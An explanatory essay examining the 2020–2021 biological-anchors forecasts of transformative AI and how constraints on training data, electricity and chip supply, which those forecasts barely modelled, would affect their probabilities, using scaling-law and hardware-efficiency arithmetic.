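# Data, electricity and chip supply: the constraints that compute-based AI forecasts of 2020–2021 left out

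## What the 2020–2021 forecasts assumed about computing power

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("Bio Anchors"), tried to predict when it might arrive by estimating when somebody could afford the computing power to train it. Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how urgently to treat the risks of AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the report the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but he no longer finds its central date, in the 2050s, plausible.

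In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained the method to lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He also used it to support a larger argument about why this century might matter more than others.

Both forecasts treated computing power as the scarce ingredient. Training a large AI model also takes data, electricity, and chip manufacturing and packaging, but the forecasts barely modelled the supply of any of these. If one of them runs short, the forecasts may put too much probability on transformative AI arriving later this century. A shortage of data may matter little, however, if models learn well from text that other models write, or from practice.

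### Training and its units

A neural network starts with random internal settings, called parameters. For each training example, the training procedure compares the network's guess with the right answer and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that would have made the guess better. Karnofsky gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats by going through a million labelled photographs.

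A language model's training examples come from text split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model is usually trained to predict the next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Cotra calculates that a person would take about 3,000 years to read that much text.

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros), more than any other training run of 2019.

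Researchers had also found that a model's error falls predictably as they make the model bigger, train it on more data and use more compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the error from those three quantities. Cotra used such fits to estimate how much data a model of a given size needs. A bigger model does more arithmetic on each example and also needs more examples, so in her estimates a model ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times as much compute to train.

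### Step one: how much compute, with 2020 methods

Bio Anchors first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then the year when someone could pay for it.

For most of her estimates Cotra used this formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)**

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a reader). H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that make up one data point. P is the number of parameters, and K and α come from the scaling fits. The expression in brackets gives the number of data points.

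She works through a modest example, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes that the network is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and that it takes an hour of play to see how well the model has learned. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the total is about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she describes as optimistic for 2020.

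The bracketed term works out at about 65 billion data points, each an hour long, which is more than seven million years of play (arithmetic from the figures in Bio Anchors). In Bio Anchors, needing more data makes training more expensive, because the computer has to process all of it, but the formula has no term for whether anyone could supply that much data.

For a transformative model, F is based on an estimate of the human brain's computation. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had investigated how much computation would match a brain, and she used a central figure of about 1e15 FLOP per second. She explained on the AI research podcast AXRP, hosted by Daniel Filan, that the brain's synapses each fire about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to between one and ten FLOP. People who think neurons do much more computation than this would use a higher figure.

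Cotra then multiplied by ten, since engineered things tend to be worse than their natural counterparts. An eye, for example, resolves more detail than a camera, is smaller and takes less energy to make. Her transformative model therefore runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. If it has the usual ratio of parameters to computation for a neural network, it has about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than her count of the synapses in a brain.

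### Horizon length

The remaining term, H, is the horizon length, which Cotra names as her biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked at once, while a StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. Someone working on a hard mathematics problem might spend an hour on it before checking the answer, and an animal under natural selection lives for years before it has reproduced or failed to. Each of these periods counts as one data point. Since compute is proportional to H, choosing a year instead of a second raises the total by a factor of about 30 million.

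Her argument for long horizons is based on how people learn. A worker who changes jobs, or a scientist who enters a new field, learns new skills from few examples, whereas the standard training procedure needs enormous numbers of them. She thinks a transformative model would need something close to the human ability. Evolution produced that ability by selecting over whole generations, so training a model to have it may also require months or years of subjective experience to distinguish a better learner from a slightly worse one.

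Cotra lists several ways around this problem. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. A long piece of reasoning may break up into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. Cotra gives customer service as an example of work that looks like a long task but probably isn't, because a model mostly has to learn to produce a sensible next sentence, and the right reply rarely depends on how the call will end.

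She divided the range into three bands, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and treated them as three hypotheses without settling on one. The short band runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium band from there to about 12 days, and the long band from there up to 32 years.

### The six anchors

Three further hypotheses are each based on a different biological quantity. An "anchor" is a guess about which biological fact best indicates how much computing power training requires.

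| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, plus an allowance for cruder methods | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized model, with feedback after about half a minute | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
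| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized model, with feedback after about nine hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized model, with feedback after about a year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's own text. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gave slightly different ones in a 2022 summary: about 1e32 for the short horizon, 1e37 for the long and 1e33 for the genome, with weights of 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long. The differences are small compared with the range of the estimates. Cotra gave Filan a range of 1e31 to 1e38, which agrees with her text.

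The lifetime anchor starts with a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which comes to 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because existing programs need far more experience than a person does. AlphaStar, for instance, trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft.

A last correction brought the median to 1e28 FLOP. She reasoned that if 1e24 FLOP were enough, some company would already have spent the few million dollars needed and built a transformative model. So she ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27.

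At the high end, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over evolutionary history was about as complex as a nematode worm, running at about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 1e21 of these ancestors were alive at any time. Over 1e16 seconds, that makes 1e41 FLOP. Few people think training would need this much, since natural selection is an inefficient way to search and Cotra lists several ways engineers could improve on it, so the anchor serves mostly as a generous upper estimate.

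The weights are a matter of judgment, and Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she had received was about them. Some readers thought the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought nothing less than the evolution anchor would be. She had tried weighting all six anchors equally and keeping only the three neural network anchors. The median barely changed in either case, but the probability for the first five or ten years did change.

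### Step two: when somebody can pay

The second half of the method needs a single measure that accounts for both better algorithms and more hardware. This measure, effective compute, is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. In an example from a later framework by Tom Davidson, hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. The anchors are all measured in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year.

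Epoch AI sets out the three trends that Cotra projected from 2025 to 2100:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. The inverse of this price, the amount of computation one dollar buys, is price-performance.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She took the cap from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
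- Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that varies with the anchor.

Together these trends multiply the effective compute a developer can afford by ten about every two and a half years. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion in 2025 at the 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 1e26 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is eight and a half orders of magnitude higher. Spending would reach 1% of American GDP, a little over $200 billion, after some 15 years. From then on, only prices and algorithms would still be improving, so a tenfold gain would take about four years. The total is roughly 25 years, which means 2050. This calculation shows how the forecast gets its date, but the result is so close to Cotra's own median partly by luck, because she calculates over whole probability distributions and this example follows a single path.

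Under these assumptions, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, twenty times in all, so it stops falling after 50 years, around 2075. Spending would also have reached its cap by then, so nearly all further progress would have to come from better algorithms, and a tenfold gain would take seven to ten years.

Bio Anchors therefore limits compute only through the money available and the price of computation. None of its three inputs is a quantity of text, electricity or chips. In the model, a developer with enough money can buy the compute at that year's price.

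An early critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, argues that Cotra was too optimistic in assuming hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years for half a century. It also objects that she entered trends like this one as single numbers, so her final distribution leaves out uncertainty about them. Correcting both points makes the forecast later and more spread out. The second objection also applies to the missing constraints, because if the affordability half of the model contains only fixed trends, it cannot account for the chance that power or chip supply falls behind.

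### The probability after 2050

Combining the two halves gives a probability for each year. Epoch AI summarizes these as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, but does not reach 90% this century. Cotra gave her median as 2050, a round number that avoids suggesting too much precision.

The forecast therefore puts 31 percentage points of probability between 2050 and 2100. Someone who accepted the model and found no transformative AI on 1 January 2050 should still give it about a 58% chance of arriving by the end of the century (31 of the remaining 53 points). Data, electricity and chips bear on this number because the forecast's largest training runs come in those decades.

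How much they would lower it depends on whether they delay the growth of compute or stop it. A delay slows the growth of a resource. A ceiling stops it at some level. Between 2050 and 2100 the curve climbs by about 0.6 points a year on average, so a delay that pushed the whole curve back ten years would take only about six points off the figure for 2100, and probably fewer, given that the climb slows toward the end. A ceiling on effective compute that took hold in 2050 would leave the probability stuck near 47%, and all 31 points would go. (This is arithmetic on the published output. A run of the model itself would differ somewhat.)

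The figure for 2100 also depends heavily on the weights. Cotra assumed that nobody develops transformative AI this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, which limits the model's probability to 90%. According to Karnofsky, the evolution anchor alone gives about 50% by 2100, so at a weight of 10% it contributes five percentage points. The other five anchors must then contribute about 73 of a possible 80 points. Under those anchors, the model treats transformative AI by 2100 as nearly certain because it assumes that compute can be bought and used once it is affordable.

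### What Karnofsky took from it

Karnofsky gives the results as a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He defines the target a little more specifically than Cotra does, as AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. At 2021 prices, he writes, training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. The forecast therefore depends on this cost falling, and on the amount AI developers can spend rising to $1 trillion and beyond, until they can afford to train such a model.

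The forecast supports a broader argument in his "most important century" series on the blog Cold Takes. Other essays in the series argue that the economic growth of recent generations cannot continue for long on a historical scale, and that AI able to automate research could cause an explosion in productivity. For that argument, the exact decade in which such AI arrives matters less than the probability that it arrives this century.

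He regarded the method as the best available but advised against treating its output as highly reliable, because it multiplies together so many uncertain estimates. The title of a follow-up essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, makes a similar point. Others rejected the method outright, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

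### What the authors conceded

Both authors recognized that something besides compute might run short. In May 2021 Cotra told Filan that transformative AI might come later than her model implied because of "bottlenecks in terms of data and environments", even once the computation was affordable and researchers knew how to use it. (An environment is the setting, such as a game or a simulated office, in which a model acts and gets feedback.) She thought this kind of uncertainty was considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty already in the model, whose estimates of the required compute span about 22 orders of magnitude.

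Cotra sets aside the question of data in passing when she discusses why models were still poor at learning new skills. She attributes this to small models and short horizons, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". The 10% probability she reserves for "none of these" is also conditional on data being available, because she defines it as the chance that even the evolution anchor's compute would not be enough "given access to the requisite data and environments". The model therefore assigns no probability to the case in which the compute exists but the data does not.

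Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" also considered training data other than text. For the long-horizon anchor, it describes many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, over episodes that last subjective years. Live human interaction could make up only a tiny part of such training, since the model would have to run much faster than real time. Compute would produce most of the experience, and the main shortage would be of worlds rich enough to be worth learning from. Running out of human text would hurt this plan much less than it would hurt a plan to train on ever more books and web pages.

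Karnofsky lists the premise that "computing power is the bottleneck" among the reasons the forecast could be too aggressive, meaning too early. He notes that training also takes researchers, experiments and, perhaps most importantly, some way of giving the AI a huge number of tries at the key task, which could prove prohibitively difficult. He still judges the forecast more likely to be too late than too early. He argues that if compute became plentiful and something else held AI back, people would have strong incentives to remove the new obstacle and several decades to do it.

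That reply is stronger for electricity and chips than for data. People can build more power stations and chip factories given money and time, so a shortage of either may only cause a delay. Money and time do much less to enlarge the stock of text that people have already written. For data, the reply holds only if a substitute exists, and the incentive to find one doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

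According to Karnofsky, Cotra thought her model was probably too aggressive over the following few years, too conservative more than 50 years out, and most useful in between. Epoch AI reports her reasoning that unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way in the short run, while in the long run researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

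That expectation had received less scrutiny than the rest because the decision at Open Philanthropy depended on the near term, especially on whether the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%. When Filan asked whether the largest training runs might take decades to finish even once someone could pay for them, Cotra answered that developers can process much of the data in parallel, which should keep the time manageable for the low and middle anchors. She was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons. She said a fuller treatment might stretch out the late part of the distribution, but she had not done one because she was focused mostly on the early part.

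## What the forecasts imply in words, watts and chips

Cotra's anchors are amounts of arithmetic, but each one also implies an amount of text, a number of chips and a supply of electricity.

The short-horizon anchor is the best starting point because it is closest to how developers train language models. Epoch AI puts it at 1e32 FLOP and Cotra at 1e31. Epoch AI's figure seems better, because Cotra's formula gives about 2e32 with the scaling numbers from her video game example (arithmetic). Readers who prefer Cotra's figure can divide the results by ten.

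### Words

Cotra's transformative model performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and a person reads three or four words in that time. Epoch AI, in a later analysis of how far AI training could grow by 2030, puts the unique text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion words. The rest is arithmetic:

- 1e32 FLOP ÷ 1e16 FLOP per subjective second = 1e16 subjective seconds, or more than 300 million years
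- 1e16 seconds × 3.5 words per second = 3.5e16 words
- 3.5e16 words ÷ 5e14 words on the web = 70

The run would need about seventy times as much text as the indexed web contains. More efficient chips would not change this number, but better algorithms might. Cotra allowed for them to cut the compute for this anchor by up to a factor of 100. If the whole gain came from learning more from each word, the run would need 3.5e14 words, about 70% of the indexed web, but if it came from doing less arithmetic per word, the run would need as much text as before. Cotra's forecast tracks only total FLOP, so it does not distinguish between these two kinds of progress.

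For the medium-horizon anchor, 3e34 FLOP is equivalent to about 1e19 words, or some 20,000 times the text on the web. Even if algorithms improved a thousandfold, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor, and all of that improvement went into reducing the data needed, the run would still need about 20 times the text on the web. But words are only a unit of measurement here, because most of this model's experience would come from doing tasks that last hours, not from text.

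A review posted under Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), argues that the framework could handle a shortage of data, because someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the compute requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering. That seems right, but the user then has to supply the data forecast.

### Electricity and chips

For the hardware, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when it did its analysis. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). It draws up to 1,700 watts once its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment is counted. Epoch AI also thinks a training run is unlikely to last more than a year, because a developer would rather start again with better algorithms. The demands of a one-year run follow by arithmetic:

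- 1e15 FLOP per second × 3.15e7 seconds = 3.15e22 FLOP per chip in a year
- 1e32 FLOP ÷ 3.15e22 = about 3.2 billion H100s
- 3.2 billion × 1,700 watts = about 5.4 terawatts (TW)
- 5.4 TW ÷ 0.477 TW = about eleven times the average output of all American power stations in 2023

These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed all year, which doesn't happen in practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed the chips would have performed 1e26 FLOP, but they performed 4e25, about 40% of that (arithmetic from Epoch AI's figures). At that rate, the 1e32 run would need eight billion chips running for a year.

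*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the price of an H100 in August 2023 as $30,000. At that price, 3.2 billion of them would cost about $95 trillion, which nobody could pay. Bio Anchors doesn't predict a run of this size at today's prices. The figures for current hardware therefore show how much improvement the forecast needs before its later-century runs become physically possible.

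Part of that improvement is already under way. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' computation per unit of energy grew about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. Another 26 years at that rate would make chips about 600 times as efficient by 2050. The 1e32 FLOP run would then need about 9 gigawatts (GW), and the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34 FLOP would still need about 2,600 GW, five to six times US electricity output in 2023.

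### How efficient chips can get

Physics partly determines whether the trend can last that long. Ho and colleagues estimated the most computation per joule that CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, could ever deliver.

A transistor is a switch that stores a bit as electric charge. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called the Landauer limit, is a few times 1e-21 joules at room temperature. A switch working that close to the limit would make too many errors, so a reliable one needs ten to a hundred times more energy. In an ordinary chip, nearly all of this energy turns into heat each time the transistor switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that the lowest achievable heat per switch is between 3e-20 and 1e-18 joules.

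Next they estimated how many switches one operation takes. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time, so the minimum is 30 switches. Real processors also need control circuits, which extend the range to 3,000. Multiplying the two ranges gives a limit between 3.3e14 and 1.1e18 operations per joule, if only the transistors used energy.

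The wires between transistors use energy too, and in current chips probably more than the transistors do. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length, its capacitance per unit length (how much charge each unit of length holds at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per unit length has hardly changed in one or two decades. Shorter wires and lower voltages would save energy, but the voltage can't fall very far before the circuits become unreliable.

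Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all these ranges and combined them. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about sixteen times the circuitry of a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9e14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. They give a 50% chance that progress stops by the time chips reach this level. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

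If chips' energy efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, it would reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit, a 207-fold gain, in the mid-2040s. The 9 GW figure assumes a 600-fold gain, which is beyond that estimate. If the estimate's errors are normally distributed on a log scale, there is only about a one in four chance that CMOS can get that far. With a 207-fold gain, the 1e32 run would need 26 GW and the medium-horizon anchor nearly 8 TW (arithmetic).

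Developers could get past this limit by computing with less precise numbers or by switching to a different technology. If they could train the model entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, the total gain over a 16-bit H100 would be more than 3,000-fold, although it is unclear whether a 4-bit operation would be as useful as one of the operations Cotra was counting. The estimate also excludes reversible logic, which recovers the stored energy instead of losing it as heat, as well as optical connections, analog computing and chips that compute inside their memory. Switching to one of these technologies could be one of the unforeseen routes that Cotra expected in the long run.

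Ho and colleagues point out that once chips stop becoming more energy-efficient, the price of electricity sets a minimum price for computation, even if the chips themselves cost almost nothing. In 2023 electricity was still a small part of the cost. Running an H100 for five years at the chip's own 700 watts would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of its purchase price. Electricity's share of the cost would grow if chips became cheaper.

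This minimum conflicts with one of Cotra's assumptions. She let the price of computation fall by six orders of magnitude, from 1e17 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6e7 joules. That is enough for about 1e22 FLOP at the central limit for 16-bit arithmetic, with nothing left for chips or cooling. So unless electricity gets cheaper or training moves to lower precision, the price should stop falling after at most five orders of magnitude, which on Cotra's schedule would happen in the late 2060s.

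The lost order of magnitude lowers the forecast probability only modestly, because each of the roughly 22 orders of magnitude in her range of estimates holds four or five percentage points on average. A limit at the pessimistic end of the range would lower it by a few points more.

### Adding better algorithms

The electricity figures so far assume 2020 algorithms. Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving for transformative AI, every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a model nobody has built yet. She also capped the total gain at between two and five orders of magnitude.

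The table applies the full gain she allowed by 2100 and calculates the power needed for one-year runs at full speed, first on H100s and then on chips at the central CMOS limit. It assumes that cooling and other overheads shrink in proportion.

| Anchor | FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Power on H100s | FLOP, Cotra's 2100 algorithms | Power on H100s | Power at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 0.5 GW | 1e26 | 5 MW | 26 kW |
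| Short horizon (1e32 version) | 1e32 | 5.4 TW | 1e30 | 54 GW | 0.3 GW |
| Genome | 3e33 | 160 TW | 3e30 | 160 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 1,600 TW | 3e31 | 1.6 TW | 8 GW |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 5 million TW | 1e34 | 540 TW | 2.6 TW |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 5 billion TW | 1e36 | 54,000 TW | 260 TW |

Better algorithms alone reduce the short-horizon run from 3.2 billion H100s to 32 million, within the range Epoch AI thinks manufacturers could supply for one run by 2030. The medium-horizon run would still need more than three times the average electricity output of American power stations in 2023. With more efficient chips as well, it needs 8 GW. That is a very large amount of power for one project, but less than 2% of that 2023 output.

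Under Cotra's own assumptions, the claim that a brain-sized model would need more electricity than a country can produce is therefore wrong for the short and medium horizons. It still holds for the long-horizon run, which needs more than five times American output, and for the evolution run, which needs more than 500 times.

For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms and chip efficiency together reduce the power needed by a factor of about 200,000. Doubling the American electricity supply, an enormous undertaking, would contribute only a factor of two. The forecast's probability for later in the century therefore depends much more on progress in algorithms and chip efficiency than on the size of today's grid. Slow grid expansion could still delay a run that needs 8 GW, or thirty such runs by competing companies.

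The two largest anchors account for nearly 20 of the 78 percentage points of probability for 2100, so if both are out of reach, a little under 60% remains. This probably overstates the loss. The table uses medians, and each anchor has a wide spread, so some of the long-horizon cases need far less than 2.6 TW. An economy that has grown for another seventy years may also produce several times as much electricity.

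The algorithmic half of the calculation is less certain. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Progress has since been much faster than she assumed, at about threefold a year by the measurements Alexander cites in Astral Codex Ten. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years, and her caps on algorithmic gains would start to matter long before 2050. If the caps are right, the fast progress of the early 2020s uses up gains she had spread over decades. If they are too low, the last column of the table overstates the electricity needed, perhaps by a lot.

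### An early warning

Some researchers looked at physical supply soon after Bio Anchors appeared. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) examined a trend that OpenAI had identified in 2018, in which the compute used for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and perhaps already had.

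Their first reason was cost. At the cloud prices of the time, a model on the trendline would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP less than a year later than that.

Lohn and Musser made a generous estimate that about 35 million AI processors entered data centres each year. On that count, by the end of 2025 a single model on the trendline would have needed every processor in the world's cloud data centres for three years. If their count was ten times too low, this would happen a year later.

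Their third reason was the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of processors, which must constantly pass results to one another. They thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Electricity wasn't among their reasons and comes up only in an endnote, which is mostly about carbon emissions.

The prediction that the trend would break was correct. The trend implied more than a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9e25 FLOP, by the end of 2021. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with 2e25 FLOP. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth in compute for the largest models at the start of the 2020s than in the previous decade.

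Growth was still very fast after the break. The earlier doubling every 3.4 months works out to about 11.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI puts the later rate at about fourfold. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, which averages 4.5-fold a year. Another 2024 CNAS publication projected that effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's level within the cost and hardware limits it expected. Lohn and Musser's arithmetic held up better than their advice to policymakers, which was to expect future progress to come more from algorithms and specialised applications than from massive increases in compute.

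Even the slower rate was about twice the growth in Bio Anchors after 2025, when cheaper chips and rising budgets together multiply physical compute by about 1.9 a year (arithmetic). Lohn and Musser identified real limits, but on a much steeper trend than the one Cotra relied on.

A shortage also matters more when the trend is less steep. On the trend that Lohn and Musser studied, demand grows more than tenfold in a year, so a tenfold shortage of chips changes the date by one year. In Cotra's forecast, a tenfold gain takes at least four years once spending reaches its cap, so the same shortage would change the date by at least four years.

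## Estimates of how much human text exists and when it runs out

Before 2022, few developers worried about running short of text. They mostly used extra compute to train bigger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the largest of its successors had 530 billion, but most of these models were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The best evidence of the time supported this. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the text needed grows as compute to the power of 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. If that law held from GPT-3 to 1e32 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for the short-horizon anchor, a simple calculation puts the run's needs at about 60 trillion tokens, a small part of what the web holds.

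### The Chinchilla result

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a very different answer. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit.

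Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, a bigger model must be trained on less text, and the best choice balances the last two terms of the loss formula. All three methods showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter.

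Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives D = √(20C/6). DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 5.76e23 FLOP, and for that budget the calculation runs:

- 20 × 5.76e23 ÷ 6 = 1.92e24
- √1.92e24 = about 1.4 trillion tokens
- 1.4 trillion ÷ 20 = about 70 billion parameters

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with the recommended balance of parameters and tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

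The older law was wrong partly because of how its experiments were set up. Developers make the adjustments to a model's parameters smaller as a training run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so measurements taken partway through, before the adjustments had shrunk, made short training look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller.

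Hoffmann and colleagues projected the needs of larger models:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76e23 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 3.85e24 | 175 billion | 3.7 trillion |
| 1.27e26 | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| 1.30e28 | 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion |

The lower rows go far beyond the models tested, and there were only two large runs to compare, Gopher and Chinchilla. Better text may also reduce the amount needed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) mentions a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is of higher quality.

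Chinchilla changed data requirements less for Bio Anchors than for developers. Cotra's formula makes data grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which means it grows as compute to the power 0.44. That is much closer to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.5 than to the 2020 exponent of 0.27. At 1e32 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule requires about 18 quadrillion tokens, or 15 quadrillion words, and Cotra's assumptions imply 35 quadrillion. Chinchilla's new implication was that ordinary language models would run short of text within a few years.

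*Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a compute forecast from 2021, includes a later note in which its author says the analysis of scaling doesn't take models like Chinchilla into account.

### The first alarm

In July 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist concluded in a widely read post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, that data, rather than model size, would now limit progress. Once a developer has used all the text there is, D in the formula stops growing, so the term B/D^β stops shrinking, however large the model becomes.

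The post compared this need with an estimate of how much good text exists, and concluded that there was enough for a model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Under the 20-token rule, such a model would need about 2.2 trillion tokens and 1.5e24 FLOP (own calculation). GPT-4, released in March 2023, used more than ten times that compute. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* also notes that the post relied on Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants, which proved to fit the data poorly. But the estimate of the stock was the bigger weakness, since developers later found several times more usable text.

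### Counting the text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) replaced that single comparison with projections of supply and demand. Most of its authors worked at Epoch AI.

Their 2022 version treated good text separately from the rest. Good text meant books, scientific papers, news, code, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, all of which had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes. They counted the kinds they could, including perhaps 10 to 30 million digital books of 100,000 words each and up to 170 million papers of 6,000 words each. They scaled this count up to about 9 trillion words, because books, papers and code made up only 30% to 50% of the training sets that developers were using.

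For text of any quality, five methods produced estimates from about 100 trillion words, based on a public web archive, to more than 100 quadrillion, based on all recorded speech. The combined estimate ranged from 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion. Villalobos and colleagues thought a single rich company could very likely get 100 trillion words. Reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide effort to record every message, phone call and video meeting.

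When they revised the paper in 2024, they measured the web more directly. They chose 100 words, found how often each occurs in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They estimated that those pages contain about 510 trillion tokens of text.

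The sample could be unrepresentative. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English, compared with 20% of web content in another survey. Correcting for this would raise the total by a factor of 2.25 at most. The units are also inconsistent, because Epoch AI's later analysis gives the indexed web as 500 trillion *words*, but 510 trillion tokens is only about 400 trillion words. With the lower figure, the short-horizon run would need about 85 times the text on the web instead of 70.

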